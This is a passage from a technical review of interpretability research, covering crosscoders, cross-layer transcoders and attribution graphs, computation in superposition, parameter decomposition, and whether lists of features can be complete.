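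Most latents' decoder vectors also changed substantially from layer to layer, even across layers where the latent remained strong, though they stayed much more similar than chance would produce. One latent persisted through the whole model while its direction changed rapidly. Features therefore do not simply persist unchanged in the residual stream. A second crosscoder, trained on the input and output of a single MLP, suggested a cause. Many of its latents were present on both sides of the MLP but had only weakly similar directions, as if the MLP had taken in the feature along one direction and output it along another.

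These observations are much stronger evidence that features persist and drift across layers than that several layers write a feature jointly. A latent whose norm grows over several layers could reflect cross-layer superposition, but one layer could also produce the whole feature and later layers amplify it. Lindsey and colleagues say that telling these apart would require further work, ideally on circuits. They also describe the study as preliminary, comparable to results presented at a lab meeting, and they assessed how interpretable the latents were only informally.

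### Whether the latents really use many layers

A crosscoder latent that writes to many layers may read from only one or two. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested this with crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four small language models. They set each layer's activation to zero in turn in the crosscoder's input and measured how much each latent's value changed. They then divided the sum of each latent's changes by its largest change. The result ranges from 1, for a latent that depends on a single layer, to 8, for one that depends equally on all eight.

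The average was about 2. The same calculation with decoder norms gave more than 7, so nearly every latent would have seemed to span all the layers if judged by the norms alone.

Whether this is a failure of the crosscoder, as Demou and colleagues regard it, depends on the kind of feature. If a feature persists, its value is available at every layer, so a latent can read it at one layer and correctly reconstruct it at all the others. But a latent that reads only one layer's part of a jointly written feature would fail to distinguish it from something else. The result therefore leaves the evidence for persistence largely intact, but gives reason to doubt that standard crosscoders have found many jointly written features.

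Demou and colleagues changed the standard crosscoder in two ways. They built the latents' vectors for different layers from a shared set of components, and during training they hid each layer's activation from the encoder 5 per cent of the time while still requiring the crosscoder to reconstruct it. Together, the changes roughly doubled the average dependence score. A language model judged that 3,319 of the modified crosscoder's latents for Gemma 2 2B represented a meaningful concept, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder, although the researchers warn that these judgments were not always reliable.

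Hiding layers during training rewards latents for depending on several layers, so the higher score reflects the new training method at least as much as the language model. The hiding also did not make the latents better detectors. On six classification tasks with Pythia-410M, the new design scored 68 with hiding and 74 without it, when latents depended on only about two layers. The standard crosscoder scored 47 and ordinary SAEs scored 65. Most of the improvement therefore came from the shared components.

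### Latents that seem to belong to one model

Decoder norms have caused similar trouble in another use of crosscoders, comparing two models. The crosscoder takes in both models' activations on the same text, and each latent has one decoder vector per model. If one model's vector has a norm near zero, that suggests only the other model has the feature. This is attractive for safety because people could inspect what changed since the last model without going through a full inventory again.

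Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found that the latents fell into three groups. Out of a million latents, between four and five thousand appeared exclusive to each model, and almost all the others had similar norms in both. Some exclusive latents made sense, but most were not immediately interpretable.

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways the sparsity penalty can create such latents when both models have the feature.

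In complete shrinkage, the feature is weaker in one model and the penalty removes it there. For example, suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and λ is 0.6. If the crosscoder writes a contribution of length c in the right direction, the loss for a model where the true length is a is

(a − c)² + 0.6c

This is smallest at c = a − 0.3, which is 0.7 for the chat model and exactly zero for the base model. The latent then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the feature is 30 per cent as strong in the base model.

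In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a feature shared by two models with a separate latent for each model. A shared latent with value z and a norm of 1 in each model adds 2λz to the penalty. Two exclusive latents with the same value add λz each, so the penalty does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they took each latent's direction in the chat model and calculated how much of it would best fit the base model's activations. If the feature is absent from the base model, that amount should be close to zero. In a crosscoder for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 latents that appeared exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

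Replacing the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed average number of the strongest latents, largely solved both problems. BatchTopK doesn't penalise the decoder norms directly, and two exclusive latents take two places where a shared latent takes one. To check the result, the researchers added exclusive latents to the base model's activations and ran them through the rest of the chat model. Measured over the first nine tokens of a response, the half of the latents with the most lopsided norms closed 50 per cent of the gap between the models' predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the original crosscoder, lopsided norms did not identify the more important latents.

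Even the better crosscoder, using all its latents, closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses. The part of the activation it didn't reconstruct contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as the latents did. A list of differences between two models can therefore be accurate about the latents it contains and still miss much of what changed.

Exclusive latents also tend to be hard to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated texts. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs twice the sparsity penalty of an exclusive one but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. An exclusive latent can match that benefit only by covering more cases.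 In simulations, the difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features and disappeared when it had 4,096 latents for 450.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) avoid this competition by reserving latents in advance. Their dedicated feature crosscoder has one set of latents for each model and a third set shared by both. The crosscoder fixes each reserved latent's decoder vectors for the other model at zero. In simulations with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually wrongly marked more features as exclusive too.

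Researchers have used a crosscoder to compare models with different architectures. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, one latent reserved for Qwen controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Steering with this latent changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect on Llama's. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, which they had not known to look for.

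With this design, the researchers decide how many latents to reserve (5 per cent in these comparisons), so exclusivity is no longer a finding. They report that most reserved latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and that some of the narrower political latents did not appear in every training run. They recommend using the method to find candidates, which other tests must then confirm. They also note that a latent can be exclusive to Qwen even if Llama represents the same concept in another way. Early attempts to compare base and fine-tuned models with this design had difficulties, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) proposes a different variant for models that differ only by narrow fine-tuning.

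### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

An ordinary crosscoder cannot show the steps of a computation, because each latent's value depends on all layers at once. A latent that writes to layer 3 may be active only because of something in layer 15. To trace causes, researchers need latents that read from one layer and write only to that layer or later ones. Crosscoders with this restriction needed three to four times as many latents to match Lindsey and colleagues' unrestricted one.

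Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply the restriction to MLPs. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it imitates the computation instead of reconstructing an activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent reads the residual stream at its own layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If zᵏ lists the values of the latents in layer k, the prediction for the MLP output of layer l is

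ŷˡ = D₁ₗz¹ + D₂ₗz² + … + Dₗₗzˡ

where the matrix Dₖₗ contains the directions along which layer k's latents write to layer l.

The researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent. The largest for Haiku had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7 per cent. When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the test used only prompts where the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80 per cent confidence.

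Half is impressive for such a drastic replacement, but too low for explaining a particular output. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version:

1. They run the original model and hold its attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at the values from that run.
2. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and at every layer and token position add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction.
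3. They calculate the effect of each active latent, token and error term on every later latent and on the output. Each effect is the source's value multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. They remove the parts with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the items while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20 per cent.

The result is an attribution graph. The corrected version reproduces the model's output exactly, but only because the error terms supply whatever is missing. The important question is how much of the graph depends on them. Ameisen and colleagues measure this in two ways. The completeness score is the share of the input to important items that comes from latents or tokens and not from error terms. The replacement score is stricter, since it counts only influence that can be traced all the way from the prompt to the output without passing through an error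 term. The paper lists these values for dictionaries of 10 million latents, and compares them with transcoders that write to a single layer:

| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

The cross-layer version explains only slightly more of each step, but its paths have fewer steps. If 0.80 survives each step, about 0.60 remains after the cross-layer version's 2.3 steps. If 0.78 survives each step, about 0.40 remains after the other version's 3.7 steps. This rough calculation almost reproduces both replacement scores, so most of the improvement seems to come from shorter paths.

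The shorter paths may leave out steps that the model takes. Given the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders show a path through seven Copenhagen latents in successive layers, and the cross-layer transcoder reduces them all to latents in layer 1. This is helpful if the later latents only repeat the first one. But the single-layer graph also shows Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer graph does not show this interaction. If the interaction occurs in the model, the simpler graph reaches the right answer by a different mechanism from the model's.

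Interventions provide some evidence that the graphs reflect what the model computes. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Reversing the latents for the final 6 of 36 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the same tens digit. The same change to the final 9 of 59 should then have given 92, but it gave 91. More broadly, the influence of one latent on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first from the model.

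These checks become less convincing as the number of layers after the intervention grows. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the corrected version and in the real model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers. Most of the case studies also changed several latents at once, at whichever range of layers had the largest effect. That can confirm that a group of latents matters, but it is a weak test of the exact path of influence.

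Error terms have no incoming connections in the graph, so tracing stops when it reaches one. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a user wrote a request for malware in mixed-up capital and lowercase letters. Haiku refused, but almost everything in the graph at those words was an error term, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the request. The transcoder probably failed because the text was unlike its training data, which is often true of the inputs that are most important for a safety check to cover.

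The fixed attention weights hide other steps. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it copied the letter of the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as correct. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since added explanations of attention weights to the graphs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) addresses the reconstruction error by learning during training how many latents may be active in each layer. The method allowed more active latents in the middle layers, which are harder to reconstruct, and had a lower error than a standard method that used more active latents overall. Outsiders can build and check such graphs on open models with the software released in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

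### One entry, but still one number

Crosscoders largely remove the need to assign each feature to one place in the network. One entry can cover a feature that persists across layers or changes direction from layer to layer, and it could in principle combine the parts of a feature that several layers write jointly. The entries are still sparse linear directions, because a crosscoder is an SAE for the activations of all layers joined into one vector. In a model with 18 layers and 4,000 numbers per layer, each latent is a single direction in a space of 72,000 dimensions, and its value scales its contribution to every layer by the same factor.

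Each crosscoder latent contributes to the layers in fixed proportions. Suppose a model recognises a famous person at layer 3 and an obscure one only at layer 10, and represents both as "is a politician". No single latent can reconstruct both cases, because its contribution to layer 3 would be either missing for the famous person or wrongly present for the obscure one. The crosscoder therefore needs at least two latents for what may be one feature.

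Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders still split curved features into many latents. A crosscoder represented Haiku's character count with ten latents along one curve. The cross-layer transcoder divides addition among many latents, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues note that other researchers describe the same arithmetic with a few circles. They say their latents may not be the most compact division, and suspect that some of the less important periodic latents are by-products of a periodic representation.

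Larger dictionaries do not settle how finely to divide features, either. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Each latent that promotes "during" was active on only some, and those in larger transcoders tended to be active on fewer prompts.

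## Computation performed in superposition

Attribution graphs describe a model's steps as latents that add to one another with fixed weights. Inside the model, neurons carry out the nonlinear steps. A layer may compute more functions than it has neurons by sharing neurons among the functions, which is called computation in superposition.

Computation in superposition produces new features from existing ones, whereas storing many features along nearly perpendicular directions only requires that they can be recovered later. For example, a model that already represents "in French" and "mentions a dog" needs a nonlinear step to produce a feature that is active only when both are. The small networks of Elhage and colleagues only had to store features, so they computed almost nothing.

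### Every pairwise AND

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, work out how neurons could be shared. Their network receives m yes-or-no features, each 0 or 1, of which at most s are active at once. It has to compute the logical AND of every pair, which is 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND exactly:

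ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

For m = 1,000 there are 499,500 pairs, so this method takes 499,500 neurons. The construction by Hänni and colleagues uses far fewer when m is large:

1. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features, all with weight 1.
2. The neuron adds up its features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so its output is positive when at least two of its features are active.
3. To read the AND of two features, a later layer averages the outputs of all the neurons that read both.

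Suppose there are 1,000 features and 5,000 neurons, and each neuron reads each feature with probability 0.1. Any two features then share about 50 neurons, and each neuron is shared by about 5,000 pairs. If only the two features in a pair are active, all 50 of their shared neurons output 1, so the average is 1. If a third feature is also active, about five of the 50 neurons read it too and output 2, which raises the average to about 1.1. The table gives the average reading for a pair when three features are active in total.

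| Active features in the pair | Other active features | Average reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.10 |
| One | 2 | 0.20 |
| Neither | 3 | 0.03 |

The exact reading depends on which neurons the features share, but averaging over 50 neurons keeps the standard deviation at 0.06 or less. A threshold of 0.6 would therefore separate true from false for almost every pair, using 1 per cent of the neurons.

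The error stays small because a neuron that reads both features of a pair is unlikely to read any other given feature. In a wider layer, each neuron can read a smaller share of the features while every pair still has enough neurons to average over. Hänni and colleagues set the probability that a neuron reads a given feature at log²m/√d for a layer with d neurons. Each pair then shares about log⁴m neurons regardless of width, and the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

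In a real model the inputs would be in superposition too. The layer can read each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction. This takes no extra neurons, since one can multiply the matrix of directions by the matrix of random connections in advance. However, the readings contain interference, which adds up over all the features that a neuron reads, so the layer has to be wider. For m features, the theorem for a single layer gives a width that grows as √m, about 32 for 1,000 features. The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3), which is 100 for 1,000 features, the width that the proofs require for networks of many layers.

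Both figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, which are large enough at this size to determine the result. With natural logarithms, log²m/√d for 1,000 features and 100 neurons is 4.8, too large to be a probability. Even in the simplest case, where each input has its own coordinate, the proof uses a width of (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the allowed error. For 1,000 features, this is at least 5 million neurons, ten times the number of feature pairs.

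The proof needs such a margin because it guarantees a small error for all pairs at once, and the example with 5,000 neurons works with a much smaller one. But 100 neurons would still be too few. Two features would each have to connect to about a third of the layer to share ten neurons on average. One more active feature would then add about 0.3 to a reading, and around 13 pairs would share no neuron. The result concerns growth rates. The required width rises much more slowly than the number of pairs, which grows with the square of m.

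### Readable by a probe, usable by a layer

Hänni and colleagues require more of a computed feature than a linear probe does. For each feature f there must be a vector r whose projection is within ε of the true value on every input:

|r·h − f| < ε

A probe can read a feature if the projection is always higher when the feature is active than when it is not, however small the margin. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the margin can be arbitrarily small, two features can both meet this condition even though there is no MLP layer after which a probe could read their AND. Under their stricter condition, two neurons are always enough to compute the AND.

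Conversely, a network may represent features it has no use for. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already represents every pairwise AND. To see why, suppose each neuron's weight for a feature is 1 or −1 at random, and no other features are active. There are four kinds of neuron for features A and B:

| Weights for A and B | Output if both are active | Output if only A is active |
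|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

If we add the outputs of the neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtract the outputs of the rest, we get 2 when both features are active and 0 when only one is. Other active features add noise, which averages out in a wide layer.

A probe would detect "in French and mentions a dog" in this layer's outputs, even though nobody trained the layer to compute anything. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain Marks's 2024 observation that probes on language models can detect arbitrary combinations of concepts. They also conclude that one should be cautious when estimating how many SAE latents a model actively uses. A dictionary trained on such a layer could contain accurate entries for combinations that later layers never use.

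### Error correction and depth

One layer's errors enter the next layer as noise in its inputs, and over many layers they can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow every layer of ANDs with a layer that cleans up the readings. It reads each feature, writes it as 1 or −1 to a random set of neurons, and rounds the total at each neuron to the nearest whole number. ReLUs can do the rounding, because the function

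3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3)

is 0 for any x up to 1/3 and 1 for any x above 2/3. A reading of 0.2 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.9 becomes 1. More ReLUs extend this to a staircase from −2 to 2. The correction fails at a neuron if the noise there exceeds a third, or if three or more active features meet there and their total is beyond the staircase.

With these layers, a network of width m^(2/3)s², again ignoring logarithmic factors, can emulate a very deep logical circuit with m features at every step on all but a negligible fraction of the sparse inputs. With 1,000 features and three active at a time (s = 3), the factor s² raises the width from 100 to 900, which is close to the number of features.

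If real models correct errors in this way, small changes to an activation should have almost no effect until they pass a threshold. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, the plateaus of this kind that Heimersheim and Mendel found in GPT-2 in 2023. The regions of low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues found at each weekday in Llama fit the same pattern, though other mechanisms could also make a model treat nearby points as the same day. Plateaus would also make steering harder to interpret, because a direction could be the right unit and still show no effect at one strength and a large effect at the next.

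The theory covers only sparse, binary features. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse, and they allow that their whole view of computation could be "thoroughly confused".

### How many functions a layer can compute

A space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, but a network can compute far fewer features in it. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this limit by counting the tasks that a network must be able to learn.

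Suppose a network has to compute 1,000 of 499,500 possible ANDs and output them in a given order. There are about 499,500 to the power of 1,000 such tasks, and the same architecture must be able to perform any of them with the right weights. The weights therefore have to contain enough information to distinguish the tasks, which is 1,000 × log₂ 499,500, or about 19,000 bits. At 8 bits per weight, that takes about 2,400 weights, roughly the number in a square matrix connecting 49 neurons to 49 others. Superposition cannot lower this limit, because the calculation does not depend on how the network works.

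In general, computing m′ features takes at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features, which is about 2 million for a layer of 4,000 neurons if we ignore the constant. Adler and Shavit show that similar limits hold for networks that make some mistakes.

This is compatible with the single-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues, in which a layer can compute all 499,500 ANDs with a width that grows only as √m. Computing every AND is one fixed task, so the layer's weights don't need to specify which ANDs to compute. The selection happens in the vectors that read out particular ANDs, which Hänni and colleagues do not count towards the width.

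Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to their limit. It computes m′ ANDs without error in a fixed number of layers, using on the order of √m′ log m′ neurons. The design depends on how many outputs each input feature affects. When each input affects only a few outputs, the network sends the inputs to small, overlapping groups of neurons, each assigned to a particular output. Adler and Shavit report that later work found this technique in small networks after ordinary training.

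These limits mean that a feature inventory cannot be exponentially long if it needs entries only for the features that a model computes. Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good estimate of its length. By a related argument, Hänni and colleagues estimate that a model can both store and compute with roughly as many features as the square of the activation's dimension, or 16 million for 4,000-dimensional activations. They recommend dictionaries of about that size, which are feasible, since Templeton and colleagues trained an SAE with 34 million latents.

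### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues seemed to have a network that had learned to compute in superposition. It had 50 neurons and computed the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs, with a lower loss than it would get by computing 50 of the functions perfectly and ignoring the other 50.

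Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another source for that advantage. Braun and colleagues had embedded the inputs along random, nearly perpendicular directions and let a residual connection carry them past the neurons. Because the directions overlap slightly, each input leaked into the others' outputs. The network was in effect learning

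y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes small amounts of the inputs together. The loss improved because the neurons fitted part of this mixture. Bhagat and colleagues found that the improvement grew with the size of M and vanished when they removed it.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network on the pairwise-AND task itself and restricted the number of neurons to push it toward an efficient solution. The circuits it learned were dense, whereas those of Hänni and colleagues are sparse. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The network only partly used the mechanism that the researchers had designed by hand.

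### Codewords for 100 functions

*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, July 2026) re-examined the model with 50 neurons, but without the residual connection, so that there was no mixture left to exploit. Heimersheim had also worked on the refutation. Each of the 100 inputs was zero 98 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1.

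When trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half the functions and ignored the rest. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more. An error of 1 on half the functions and 0 on the rest gives an average squared error of 0.50, while an error of 0.75 on all of them gives 0.56, so training on squared error favours ignoring half the functions. The average fourth powers are 0.50 and 0.32, so training on the fourth power favours spreading the error across all the functions.

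The new network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3 per cent of its mean, compared with 100 per cent for the network trained on squared error. Every tested exponent from 2.5 to 8 gave a similarly even spread. A network that computes 50 functions exactly and ignores the others has about 28 times the fourth-power loss of the new network. Adding the best constant offset to the ignored outputs only reduces this to 26 times.

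The mechanism is visible in the weights, which cluster around 0.34 and −0.02. Each input has large weights to five to seven neurons, a set that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call its codeword. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When one input is positive, the neurons in its codeword activate, and the ReLU sets the small negative values at the other neurons to zero. The output weights then recover the input from the pattern of active neurons. They are almost exactly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them.

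Sharing neurons works because codewords need not overlap much. Five neurons can be chosen out of 50 in about 2.1 million ways, and two random choices share half a neuron on average. Some interference remains, and the network limits it by making every output too small. For a single active input, the output is about 0.81 times the correct value.

To check that the codeword identifies the input, the researchers took the neuron values that one input produces and placed them on the codeword neurons of another. For every pair of inputs with codewords of equal length, the output for the second codeword was the largest. This confirms the interpretation of the weights but adds little evidence, because the transplanted values are all similar in size and so closely resemble those the second input would have produced.

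As a more demanding test, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rebuilt the network using only the pattern of codewords and three numbers: one value for all the large weights, one for all the small weights, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times the original's. They then replaced the learned codewords with artificial ones of five neurons each, spread evenly over the neurons and adjusted to overlap as little as possible. This gave a loss 1.12 times the original's, compared with 1.90 times for purely random codewords. The particular neurons assigned to an input therefore hardly matter, as long as the codewords are short, balanced and well separated.

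This is good evidence that training can find the kind of solution Hänni and colleagues proposed, though only in a simple case. The network computes only twice as many functions as it has neurons, in one layer, and each function depends on a single input, so the network does not combine features. It was also trained to minimize the fourth power of its error, unlike language models. A larger version with 500 neurons and 1,000 functions also spread its error evenly, but the researchers did not check whether it used codewords.

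### A network that learns a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, found similar codes in a network trained with a loss much like the one used for language models. The network receives a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary and has to output a probability distribution that is uniform over exactly those tokens.

A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a fixed random set of positions, its hash, and adding the item switches those positions on. A lookup checks whether all of an item's positions are on. The answer is never wrong for an item in the set, but an absent item can look present if other items have switched on all its positions. For example, if the hashes of three items are {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {1, 5}, adding the first two makes the third look present.

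In Gibson's network, each token has a hash of hidden neurons. The hidden layer turns the weighted sum into an approximate record of which positions are on, and a token gets the highest score only if its whole hash is on. The network was usually close to perfect, but it made the same kind of errors as a Bloom filter. In rare cases, it gave an extra token about the same probability as the correct ones. In the false positive that Gibson examined, the other tokens' hashes covered the extra token's whole hash. Two tokens with all but one position covered also received some probability.

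Gibson's explanation is incomplete because it does not account for why the output is so nearly uniform, and he says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters. Still, the two studies together make it more plausible that training produces computation in superposition, because the codes are similar even though the tasks and losses differ.

### Interference as part of the mechanism

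Every feature in a network that computes in superposition can be one-dimensional and readable along its own direction. A complete inventory of the features is therefore possible in principle, but it would not show how they interact. For example, one network might refuse a request when features A and B are both active, and another when A and C are. Both inventories would contain A, B, C and a feature for refusal. The networks differ in their weights, and the difference is spread over many neurons that also process other pairs of features.

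One could add an entry to the inventory for each combination of features, such as "A and B". A transcoder does something like this when it gives a latent to each function that the neurons compute jointly. But such an inventory lists only the functions that the network approximates, and leaves the interference between them to the error terms.

That interference can matter for behaviour. In the example with 5,000 neurons, a text might activate 20 features but neither feature in a given pair. Each of the pair's 50 shared neurons then reads two of the 20 active features on average, and the average output is 1.12. The layer therefore signals that both features in the pair are present when neither is, whereas an account in terms of features and their ANDs would predict zero. The proofs of Hänni and colleagues do not cover this case because they assume that few features are active. However, a text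 could activate many features at once, and a safety check has to cover unusual inputs.

Interference can also be useful. In Gibson's network, overlap between the hashes of tokens in the same input helps, because together they switch on fewer positions and are less likely to cover another token's hash by accident. The hashes must still be distinct across the whole vocabulary. Whether overlap helps or harms therefore depends on which features occur together, as in the circle of months that Prieto and colleagues found. Treating all overlap as noise around the true features would miss part of how the network works.

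### Looking for units in the weights

If the weights determine how features interact, one could divide up the weights instead of the activations. Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each of which should correspond to one piece of the computation. For a given input, removing all but a few components should leave the output unchanged.

Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), the paper that also contained the model with 50 neurons. Their method looks for components that meet three conditions:

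- They add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Each component is as simple as possible, which in practice means that its matrices have low rank.

For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the most important components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

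Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published later in 2025, starts from smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each term is a subcomponent, which projects the activation onto the direction v and writes the result along the direction u. For each input, a small additional network predicts each subcomponent's importance, from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and the output should stay the same whatever the random numbers are. Training also pushes the predicted importance down, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary.

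Randomly removing unnecessary subcomponents is a stricter test than removing them all at once. Two of them might have large effects that cancel, which would go unnoticed if the method always removed both.

The most recent version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds removals chosen to disturb the output as much as possible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies it to a language model. The paper reports that the decomposed model behaves similarly to the original and that the subcomponents are highly interpretable. Subcomponents in attention layers have specific roles and typically span several heads, so a list with one entry per head would divide the computation in the wrong places. The paper describes how pairs of subcomponents interact to determine where attention goes, which an inventory of features leaves out. It also describes editing the model's weights by hand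 to change the algorithm the model uses. A successful edit is stronger evidence than interpretability scores because it requires the description to match what the weights do.

Decomposing the weights still relies on directions, though. A subcomponent reads along one direction and writes along another, so it is as one-dimensional as an SAE latent. Rotating the weekday circle by one day, for example, would take two subcomponents, and the choice of axes would be as arbitrary as it is for the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* therefore clusters subcomponents into larger components, which raises the same question of how to separate one unit from the next.

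Interference also complicates parameter decomposition. In the network with 50 neurons, a natural decomposition has one component for each of the 100 functions, consisting of the weights into and out of that function's codeword. When only one input is active, its component is enough to produce the correct output. But the real network also produces small errors at other outputs whose codewords overlap with the active one. Reproducing these errors requires the other components as well, so the decomposition is no longer sparse. Leaving them out omits the errors from the description.

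Braun and colleagues built their model partly to test parameter decomposition on shared neurons. The model turned out not to compute in superposition, so results on it cannot show that the methods handle computation in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to test the methods on their own network, because its mechanism is now largely known.

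## Whether a list of one-dimensional features could be complete

Elhage and colleagues hoped to make statements about every feature of a model. Such statements depend on a complete list of features, but a list can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another. Its entries might span the activation space, combine a few at a time to reconstruct any activation, be enough to predict what the model computes, or include everything a safety check needs. Enumerative safety requires this last kind of completeness.

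### Four senses of "complete"

A list of directions spans a 4,000-dimensional activation space if weighted sums of them reach every point, which is easy to achieve. Any 4,000 directions do this as long as none of them is a weighted sum of the others, and randomly chosen directions almost always meet this condition. If the weights cannot be negative, as in an SAE, 4,001 well-chosen directions are enough. The 4,000 coordinates are a complete list in this sense, but reading through them is not a practical way to find a concept such as deception.

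It is harder to rebuild each activation from a few entries to within a stated error. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of increasing size on the residual stream of GPT-2. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when the reconstruction replaces the activation, where 0 is the result of setting the activation to zero.

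| Latents | Active per token | Squared error | Prediction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 0.915 |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 0.955 |
| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 0.971 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 0.978 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 | 0.980 |

The first three steps each quadruple the number of latents, and they reduce the error by 31, 23 and 17 per cent respectively. A team could therefore choose an acceptable error and train a dictionary that is complete to that standard. But a useless dictionary could also meet the standard, such as one with an entry for every activation in the training data. It would rebuild each activation perfectly with a single active entry, but would be no easier to read than the data.

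A list of features can predict the model's computation only if it comes with rules for how the features combine. If the rules can be as long as the model, any set of directions that spans the space meets this requirement, because the weights can be rewritten in terms of those directions without changing the outputs. The requirement is therefore a useful test only if the list and rules together are much simpler than the weights. Attribution graphs are the most developed attempt at such a description, and they still rely on error terms.

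Judging whether a list of features covers everything a safety check must detect requires a standard from outside the network. Whether a recommendation or a piece of code is dangerous depends on what happens when someone uses it, which activations do not determine.

### Entries that describe the data

A dictionary can describe the activations accurately and still list the wrong features. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a 2025 post from the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which give the shortest description of how the activations vary, from features of the model, which make its chain of causes and effects as simple as possible. An SAE trained on one layer targets the first kind, and the post constructs several cases in which the two differ.

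In the simplest case, a network receives two numbers, x and y, and processes them independently. In the data, however, every pair (x, y) lies on one complicated curve. The activations therefore reflect the curve, so an investigator would find it there and might conclude that the network uses the curve in its computation.

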